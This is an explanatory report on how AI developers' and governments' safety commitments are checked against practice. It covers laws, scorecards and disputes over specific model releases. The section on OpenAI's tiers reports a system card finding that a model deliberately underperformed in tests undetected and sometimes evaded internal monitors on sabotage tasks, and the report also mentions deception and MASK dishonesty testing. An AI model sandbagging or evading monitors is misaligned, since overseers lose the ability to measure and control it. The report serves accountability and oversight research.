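# Checking AI Safety Commitments by Developers and Governments Against Local Practice

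## Who promises what, through which channels, and who has to carry it out

AI developers and governments promise to test models before release, guard them against theft, report accidents, and hold back systems that are too dangerous. Chief executives, ministers and lawyers make these promises, but engineers, contractors, cloud companies, civil servants and city offices have to carry them out, often without having seen the original wording. Checking a safety commitment against local practice means comparing that wording with what these people do.

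In May 2024, sixteen organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Samsung, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Among other things, they promised to invest in safeguards to protect their unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal insiders. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

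Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, turns the promise into rules for staff. Its web page, last updated in July 2026, describes two-party controls on its models, access checks for each user and multifactor authentication. Keeping the promise then depends on whether the second party reads each request before approving it. Other firms host part of the infrastructure. Their contracts with Anthropic require them to maintain a documented security programme and undergo independent audits, and suppliers must apply equivalent standards to their own suppliers. A technician at a hosting company may therefore carry out the Seoul promise without knowing about it.

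### Terms

A commitment is a public or formal statement that an organisation will do, or refrain from doing, something for safety. A channel is the route by which the organisation makes the commitment, such as a summit pledge, company policy, legal filing, testimony or advertisement. Local implementation is what the responsible team, contractor, product, reseller, agency or regional office does in practice. An implementation gap is a difference between that practice and the commitment. A gap can arise without dishonesty, for example when a technician has an old manual.

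A safety framework is a document that describes how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A statutory framework is the version a developer publishes to comply with a law that requires it to publish and follow such a document. A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model.

An indicator is a yes-or-no question, drawn from the text of a commitment, that evidence can settle, such as "Did a second person approve every access to the weights in March?" Safeguard coverage is the share of a model's points of use where a promised protection is running. An external review is an assessment of a developer's safety claims by an outside body that sees non-public evidence. A back-check tests an inspector by independently measuring a site again after the inspector's visit. Compelled disclosure is documents or testimony obtained by subpoena,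 court order or a regulator's legal demand.

### The channels and their force

In July 2023 seven American developers made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing before release and the security of weights, with no penalty for breaking them. The Seoul commitments are also voluntary, but more exact. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. A company's approach "may evolve" if the company explains the change publicly, and it may withhold information if disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. Publication was the only item with a date, and it was uneven. An early list in *Frontier AI Safety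 Policies*, kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, still had seven signatories without a framework.

A company that voluntarily publishes a framework also interprets it and may amend it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and updated it in February 2026. Since December 2025 it has also had a Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy California's law and other regulation, but it still calls the older policy voluntary. According to Anthropic's summary, the voluntary policy contains the thresholds for automated AI research, while the compliance framework covers the assessment of cyber offence. Anyone checking whether Anthropic has broken a promise must therefore first find out which document contains it, because only the compliance framework is meant to fulfil a legal duty.

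System cards mix mandatory and voluntary statements. California lets a developer put its mandatory disclosures about a new model in the card, so a sentence with legal consequences can appear next to one the developer chose to add.

US law punishes false statements in testimony and marketing more readily than broken promises. A witness who knowingly makes a materially false statement to Congress risks prosecution, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising. Both rules apply more easily to claims about present facts, such as "we test every model", than to plans, which a speaker can sincerely hold and later drop.

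Contracts are legally binding, but usually only the parties can enforce them, and outsiders seldom get to read them. They can also override public law. For example, California's statute does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Agreements between states range from treaties, which are binding under international law, to political statements such as the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which are not. In both cases, each government has to turn the agreement into instructions for its own officials.

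### Laws that turn a framework into a duty

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on "large frontier developers", meaning companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights and internal governance to ensure implementation. The law sets no thresholds for the framework itself. The developer chooses what to promise, and the state can then penalise it for breaking those promises.

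A separate clause bars materially false or misleading statements about how the company implements its framework or complies with it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Amendments lowered that maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis.

Supporters valued the law more for its legal force than for its content. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did, and that without them competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. This is a fair argument for making promises binding, but it doesn't address the weakness of the design, which is that a developer can avoid breaking its promises by promising little. Anthropic also conceded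 that a threshold of 10^26 operations may miss some powerful models.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report the theft of weights from the hosting company if no such harm followed. The theft might still expose a breach of the framework's security chapter, which is itself a violation.

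New York and Illinois copied most of this text, including the definition of an incident. New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the reporting time to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations. It also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services with power to write further rules.

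Illinois added an audit requirement with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier developers. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the final text, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. It also requires an assessment of internal controls that covers the developer's employees and contractors, which brings the law closer to local implementation than anything in the California or New York statutes.

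In September 2026, California passed two laws that regulate who may conduct AI audits. They do not require any developer to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is wrong on this point.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties by law rather than through a document of the developer's choosing. These duties have applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories and a refusal by Meta, which argued that the Code restricts innovation. Meta must still comply with the Act. The European Commission's *GPAI code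 of practice* page records that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so xAI must show in some other way that it meets its remaining duties.

The Commission's enforcement powers began a year after the duties took effect. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. Withholding requested information is itself a ground for a fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page.

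| Law | In force | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | No duty |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Every year |
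| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026 | "Without undue delay", for models with systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No yearly duty; the Commission can evaluate models |

A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

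The state laws may not last in their current form. No federal statute overrides them so far, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors now wants it to spare state laws that protect people better than the federal rule would.

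### Who carries it out

Inside a company, the first level is the team that runs the tests, approves access or decides that a model is ready. Contractors and vendors come next, working under terms that the developer writes but cannot constantly monitor. They are also badly placed to complain, because SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the Assembly's analysis, the Legislature removed contractors from this protection.

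Safeguards can also differ by product. A developer may sell one model as a consumer app, as a programming interface and through resellers, and a safeguard in the app may not exist in the others. Anthropic discloses this for child abuse imagery. It compares uploads to its own services with a database of known images, and on Claude.ai it also runs classifiers that look for new ones. Its "third-party partners maintain their own screening and detection systems." Customers can reach the same models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so safeguard coverage for a promise about Claude depends partly on companies that did not make the promise. Safeguards can differ by country too. Claude is available in more than 170 countries, but the banner that directs voters to reliable election information appears only in select ones.

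A government's promise passes from the head of government to a ministry, then to an agency, and in a federal country also to states and cities with powers of their own. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, and the Attorney General enforces the law in court. In Illinois, the reports go to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The European Commission works through its AI Office. The state laws also contain promises by the states themselves, some with dates. Yearly public summaries of incidents must begin in California on January 1, 2027, in New York a year later, and in Illinois by the start of 2029. Cities have little say over developers, since California and Illinois both bar them from regulating frontier models in this field, but they can still decide how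 they buy and use AI themselves.

### Five possible findings

A check can show that an organisation kept its commitment, broke it, or rewrote it before it applied. It can also show that the commitment is too vague to judge or that the available evidence is insufficient.

It is easier to prove that a commitment was broken than that it was kept. If a company requires two people to approve each access to model weights, a single access without a second approval proves that the rule failed. To conclude that the company kept the rule, a checker needs records of every access, or a representative sample, from both the company's machines and the vendor's.

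More evidence cannot fix a vaguely worded commitment. The Seoul signatories affirmed that they would "invest in cybersecurity", and a company that spends any money on security has done so. The same document sets a better standard for risk thresholds, under which people should be able to assess whether a model has crossed one.

Rewritten commitments need their own category, separate from kept and broken ones. If a company's framework promises stronger security for any model above a certain capability, and the company deletes that promise a month before training such a model, it has not broken the promise, but recording it as kept would reward the deletion. SB 53 allows the change if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so anyone who saved the old version can compare the two.

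The last finding applies when a commitment is clear but outsiders cannot get the evidence to check it. Access logs, for example, could quickly show whether a developer follows the two-person rule, but outsiders do not have them. Better access can move a commitment out of this category, as the Illinois audits may do from 2028. Much of the information that states collect will stay out of public view, however. California's public records law does not cover incident reports or summaries of risk from internal use. The state's yearly summary will contain only anonymised totals, so readers will not be able to tell from it which developer was involved in an incident.

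## Scoring developers on what they publish

Outsiders can't see a company's logs, but they can read its blog posts, model documentation and policies, and several groups have scored companies on these. The method is cheap, needs no permission and covers many companies at once. But it measures what companies disclose, and they may do more or less than that.

### From eight pledges to thirty questions

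Researchers have examined the White House commitments more closely than any others. Eight more companies joined the first seven in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The scores given here are from their conference paper, which differs slightly from an earlier preprint.

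The White House document lists eight commitments in three pages, none of which specifies what would count as keeping it. Wang and colleagues divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt. Three indicators cover red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Four cover sharing information on risks, three cover the security of model weights, and two cover rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Another four cover marking AI-made sound and images so people can trace their origin, and seven cover public reporting on each model. The last seven cover research on societal risks and work on society's "greatest challenges".

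Each indicator adds one point to a company's total, so a commitment counts for more if its wording contains more separate promises. A company can earn seven points for documenting its model thoroughly but only three for protecting the model's weights.

The team then collected blog posts, technical reports, safety frameworks and similar material that the companies had released by December 31, 2024. They also ran one query per company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service, and read the documents it linked to. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, reasoning that companies should control their own scores by choosing what to publish. That is fair to the companies, but it also means that a company can raise its score by publishing more, without changing its practices.

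Two of the authors then independently scored all 480 pairings of a company with an indicator, judging whether the company had shown that it kept its word, and backed each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The paper describes this as substantial agreement, but it is less impressive than it sounds, since two people scoring by coin toss would agree on about half. The team also refined its criteria as disagreements came up instead of fixing them before seeing the evidence. The authors blame much of the disagreement on the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

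### One indicator worked through

The seventh commitment includes the phrase "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". These teams look for misuse of a product and try to stop it. To pass, a company had to name such a team and show in its documents that the team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

Google passed because its trust and safety team carries out ethics reviews and impact assessments before a launch. Inflection, a smaller developer, passed because its safety team can block malicious users. Every other developer failed, including OpenAI. Wang and colleagues give reasons for each score in the appendix to their preprint. Anthropic had described safety as a goal of the whole company, but the researchers found nothing on the powers of a trust and safety team. Microsoft had a responsible AI council, but the researchers did not accept it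 as a substitute.

Salesforce's result depends on which wording of the criterion is used. The appendix passes the company for funding research staff who work on trust and responsible AI, but the text of both versions lists only Google and Inflection. The main text accepts resources "and/or" authority, while the appendix's table of criteria requires both. Salesforce had shown only resources, so it passes under the main text's wording and fails under the table's.

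We can't learn much about the teams themselves from what developers publish. Microsoft's staff may have plenty of power that the company never wrote about, and nobody asked Google's reviewers whether they had ever stopped a launch.

### What the sixteen companies scored

OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues report a mean of 54% in their abstract and 53.3% in their results, but the sixteen scores they list average 52.5%.

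Weight security had the lowest average, at 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each met two of the three indicators. The results section gives the average as 22.9%, which cannot be right. The five companies that scored above zero got at most two thirds each, so the average could not exceed 20.8%.

Some of the eleven zeros are weak evidence that a company failed to protect its model weights. Several signatories mostly do not develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Meta was scored on Llama 3.3, whose weights it publishes, although the commitment concerns proprietary and unreleased weights.

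The highest average, 92% for marking sound and images, needs even more caution. Companies whose main models produce neither received all four points automatically, which is how Inflection got four of its 11 points. Among the eight companies whose main models do produce sound or images, the average was about 84%, still the highest for any commitment. A point shows that a company has described a marking system, but tests are needed to show whether the marks survive on real platforms.

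Companies also earned points for belonging to industry bodies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the authors accepted Forum membership as evidence for two information-sharing indicators. This added 6.7 percentage points to members' scores, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. All sixteen companies also gained a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, though the authors found no sign that members share sensitive information there.

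### What a zero or a one can prove

A zero means that the search found too little public evidence. It does not establish a breach because, as the authors acknowledge, most of the commitments do not require companies to publish proof. Companies also have a legitimate reason to keep security details private, since a full description of the defences around a model's weights would help someone steal them.

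Anthropic said it was introducing two-party controls to protect its model weights, and it received a point for security practices. It received no point for limiting access to staff who need it, because the document the scorers consulted discussed access management without specifically mentioning weights. OpenAI received a zero for detecting insider threats. The scorers cited an article about the company hiring someone to investigate its own employees, but the rules did not allow points for press coverage of that kind.

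A score of one can overstate how well a company meets a commitment. Meta received the point for protecting children because it partners with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child sexual abuse. Wang and colleagues awarded the point even though they note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of such abuse. They credited any constructive step and did not subtract for conduct that worked against the commitment.

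The seven indicators on public reporting can be checked from documents alone, because a company that promises to publish its model's limitations keeps that promise by publishing them. A zero on one of these indicators comes close to showing a breach if the search was thorough. OpenAI failed two of the seven, on limitations and on appropriate uses, despite its high total. For the other 23 indicators, a document is only a company's account of what its staff do.

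Even a perfect account would cover only part of a company's business. For indicators about a particular model, the authors looked only at each company's flagship. For Microsoft they chose Phi-4, although the company also sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could argue that some of its promises had not yet taken effect.

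The scores also cannot show whether signing changed anything. A company that already ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, earns the same point as one that started a scheme because of the pledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment, which would help to distinguish these cases. Anthropic already keeps a page that matches its commitments to its actions. Self-reports also need checking. Salesforce, for example, said its bug bounty fulfilled one commitment but did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

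### Scoring the promises themselves

An earlier question is what a company's safety framework commits it to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. The researchers, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, ignored system cards and research papers. They argue that a paper may describe an experiment the company has since dropped, while a framework is a standing commitment.

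The assessment used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Each criterion has a checklist and a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%. On internal audit, for example, Microsoft scored 50% because its framework mentions "independent internal audit" without saying whether the auditors examine AI risks or only procedure. Seven companies scored zero on that criterion. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored the fourth, and two colleagues then reviewed the results for consistency.

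The median total was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. These percentages cannot be compared with the White House scores, because these criteria are far more demanding. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They took the criteria from a paper led by Siméon Campos, who is also one of the scorers, so readers who reject SaferAI's idea of good risk management have little reason to accept the totals. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasoning behind all 780 scores.

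Their most useful figure combines the highest score that any company reached on each criterion, using the usual weights. An imaginary company that copied every best provision would score 54%, three times the median. It would copy its dedicated risk officer from Anthropic, its management risk committee from G42 and its safety drills from NVIDIA. Some company has already made each of these promises, which answers, at least on paper, the objection that stronger promises are impractical. It is less certain that one company could keep them all at once. The researchers point out that firms outside the top rank may write ambitious documents because nobody presses them to follow through.

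The gap between the median and this ceiling varies by subject. In governance, the median is 20% and the ceiling is 75%, and companies could copy many of the practices they lack from banks or airlines. In risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39%, which suggests that the industry does not yet know how to write good commitments in that area.

Even the 18% median overstates the industry's performance, because only companies that had published a framework received a score. Stelling and colleagues name six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had promised frameworks but not produced them. Counting each as zero would lower the median to 13.5%.

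### Promises that nobody can break

Low scores often reflect phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which many frameworks attach to important actions such as pausing development. One example is Google DeepMind's wording on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. An earlier version of its framework stated that the company's safety case "will be updated" through further testing and revised threat models. In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

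If the company leaves a safety case untouched for a year, an inspector with access to its files could report a broken promise under the earlier wording, but under the later wording could report only that nobody had deemed an update necessary.

Thresholds have the same problem when they rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms that others can verify.

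Some frameworks also tie a company's duties to its rivals. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Google DeepMind allows itself to weigh how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. To check such a promise, an inspector would also need evidence about other companies' models. These provisions also let standards ratchet downward, since each company that lowers its standard lowers the baseline for the rest.

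Stelling and colleagues see a case for this flexibility, since a company still learning to manage a new risk may do better to revise its methods than to follow a rigid rule it wrote two years earlier. That reasoning supports treating frameworks as working documents, but California now treats them as binding promises.

The scores measure whether a framework describes a process, not how good that process is, so a company can score well with a threshold set too high to ever be triggered. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's leading score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with a version that drops its commitment to pause unilaterally.

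### The Seoul tracker and the AI Safety Index

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen Seoul signatories in February 2025, when their frameworks were due. It concluded that most of them, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had fallen short of some part of what they promised. According to METR's list, Meta had published a framework by then and xAI a draft, so the Midas Project was judging what the documents said as well as whether they existed. Anyone can confirm that a framework is missing, but whether a published one is good enough depends on the grader, and the Midas Project campaigns for stricter conduct. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive behaviour by models.

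The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which appears twice a year and aims to put companies under reputational pressure. The July 2026 edition covers nine developers, including the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded the developers using 37 indicators in six categories. They drew on policies, research, news reports, company disclosures and a survey the institute sent to each developer.

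No company earned more than a C+ in the 2026 AI Safety Index. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* gives Anthropic's score as 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July, the same three scored 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76. The rise is hard to interpret because the number of companies and indicators has changed between editions. Axios reported that the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached dangerous thresholds.

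The voluntary survey lets companies supply information they have not published elsewhere. Five of the nine answered it, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and three of those four received an F. Readers cannot tell from the grades whether a company has poor safety practices or just disclosed little, although refusing to answer a safety survey is itself a reason for some doubt.

Critics also point out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. A panel with different views might weigh the same evidence differently, though that does not make the grades wrong. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open models, whose users can add safety controls to suit their own setting. This objection has some force, because the index examines only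 developers and would miss controls added by their customers. It would be stronger if Mistral had shown that its customers do add them.

### Where the scorecards agree

| Scorecard | Material | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Sixteen companies' own publications, to the end of 2024 | 30 yes-or-no indicators | From 83% (OpenAI) to 13% (Apple) |
| Stelling and colleagues | Twelve safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria | From 34% (Anthropic) to 8% (Cohere) |
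| The Midas Project | Sixteen companies' response to the Seoul commitments | The project's own grades | Most fell short of some part |
| Future of Life Institute | Public material on nine companies, plus a survey | Seven reviewers, 37 indicators | From C+ (Anthropic) to F (three companies) |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three numerical rankings. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent rankings would provide, because the scorers read many of the same documents. If both companies described better safety practices than they followed, all three rankings could overrate them.

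Lower in the rankings, the order depends on what the scorers count. Stelling and colleagues place Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who also consider research and conduct, place Google DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A buyer or regulator using a ranking therefore has to decide first whether strong promises or a broader safety record matters more.

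Wang and colleagues found less public evidence for securing model weights than for any other White House commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that the best frameworks are much more precise about information security than about safeguards against misuse, with ceilings of 74% and 40%. These results are compatible because some companies can evidently write a security promise that an inspector could test, but outsiders lack evidence that staff follow it.

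## Comparing a developer's statements with one another and with each release

A scorecard grades a company once, based on the documents it had published by a certain date. But most safety promises apply again each time the company releases a model, and companies tend to describe the same promise in slightly different words in several places. Anyone who keeps a list of these statements can compare them with one another and check them against each release.

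The list covers one subject at a time, such as the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, and includes everything the developer has said about it. Each entry records the channel, the date, the version of the document, the trigger (the event or finding that puts the promise into effect) and the promised action. For each new model, the checker then determines whether the trigger had occurred by release day and whether there is evidence of the action.

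A checker knows when to expect extra tests if a developer promises them for "any model rated High for cyber capability", but not if it promises them for "dangerous models". Recording the policy's version keeps the checker from judging a model released in February by a policy rewritten in April. The method's main weakness is that developers rate their own models, so they have a large say in whether a commitment applies.

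### OpenAI's risk tiers

OpenAI has two documents on severe risks. The older Preparedness Framework rates models as High or Critical in certain dangerous capabilities. On May 28, 2026, the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its statutory framework for California and summarises its approach for the EU's Code of Practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older document "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

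The new framework covers cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its risk tiers, numbered 1 to 3, describe what a model can do.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and its system cards for all three releases gave no tier in any category. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

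The list should also include OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced the model's cyber rating two days before the release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which gave the full set of ratings.

| Channel | Date or version | Trigger | Action promised or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory framework | May 2026 text | Decision to accept a model's remaining risk | Review the tiers for each category |
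| Statutory framework | May 2026 text | Launch of a covered model | Publish "details" of the risk assessments |
| Announcement of the framework | May 28, 2026 | None | None |
| Web page on Astra | September 1, 2026 | Critical cyber capability | Stronger safeguards |
| Astra's system card | September 3, 2026, with later revisions | Launch of Astra | Critical for cyber, High for biology and chemistry, below High for AI self-improvement |
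| Statement to *Fortune* | September 14, 2026 | The allegation | None |

The Midas Project's reading has support in the text. OpenAI writes that when it assesses whether to accept a remaining risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", and that sentence includes no exception. On cyber offence, it adds that "we use these measurable thresholds for decision-making". It also promises to publish details of its assessments when a model launches.

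The text also supports OpenAI's reading. The company commits to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and never expressly promises to publish a tier. The framework has no table of tiers for harmful manipulation, so nobody could assign that risk a tier. It has a table for loss of control, but OpenAI warns that, except for risks from AI self-improvement, these tiers "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially". Forlini says the framework assigns a tier in all four categories and attaches particular mitigations to each tier, which is more than the text contains.

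On balance, the framework commits OpenAI to using the tiers but not to publishing them, so a system card without tiers is weak evidence of a breach. The written justification that OpenAI says it prepares for accepting a model's risks would be better evidence. If the justification for Astra leaves out the tiers, OpenAI broke its commitment, even if the system card lists them.

For two categories, readers can work out the tier themselves. OpenAI rated Astra Critical because, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. That ability is very close to the definition of Tier 3 for cyber offence. The High rating for biology and chemistry covers help that would let novices create known threats, which corresponds to Tier 2.

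Loss of control is harder to translate because the nearest rating in the Preparedness Framework is for self-improvement, whereas the tiers also cover a model's ability to deceive people and evade monitoring. Tier 2 describes a model that can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". According to the system card, Astra stayed undetected while deliberately underperforming in tests, and it "can sometimes evade our internal monitors" when asked to do certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. An outsider can't tell from this whether OpenAI would place Astra in Tier 1 or Tier 2.

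The company's caveats therefore give it the best excuse for not publishing a tier in the category where one would be most informative. A careful reader loses very little from the missing tier for cyber offence, because the wording there is firmest.

### The safeguards clause for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI and the Midas Project had already argued over the February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project claimed this rating required safeguards under the Preparedness Framework against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

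OpenAI answered that the safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to operate independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it released with the model.

That clarification needs its own entry in the list, dated to the release. The clarified clause has two conditions, but critics had read the original as having only one. A company can clarify a badly drafted sentence in good faith, but if it does so while releasing a model that benefits from the clarification, readers can't tell whether it is interpreting the commitment or amending it. Whichever reading is correct, OpenAI should have settled the wording before the release, as the Midas Project argued.

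Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he saw no ambiguity after reading the documents. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, so the article gives the accuser's view. Gallagher also found a tension in the safety report. OpenAI says in the introduction that it is "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledges on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

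OpenAI's reading also makes the promise harder to check. The company has no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If nobody can measure long-range autonomy well, the developer in effect decides case by case whether the safeguards apply. California's Attorney General would not say whether the office was investigating.

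### Google's Deep Think update

The next dispute was about whether Google had released a new model or improved a mode of an old one. On February 12, 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a risk assessment when the company first deploys a new frontier model externally. According to Gallagher, it calls for another when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also carried out additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was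 safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, 2026). Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, described the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation. The Midas Project infers that the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to evaluations of that model's predecessor.

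This is plausible but unproven. "Technical foundation" could be a loose description of shared methods, and longer reasoning can raise a score without a new model. But the trigger for updates doesn't depend on whether it is true. A score that nearly triples looks like a material increase in performance, even if part of the gain comes from extra computation.

Google's second reply is still consistent with it having kept the promise, because the clause Gallagher quotes concerns carrying out evaluations, not publishing them. Outsiders don't know what the additional evaluations tested or when Google ran them. The public evidence doesn't establish that Google broke the promise, but it does show that the first reply was incomplete.

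### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI set a numerical limit, which makes its case much easier to judge. In February 2025 xAI (2025) published a draft framework and planned to release an updated version within three months. It took six. In the version of August 20, 2025, xAI made deployment conditional on "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

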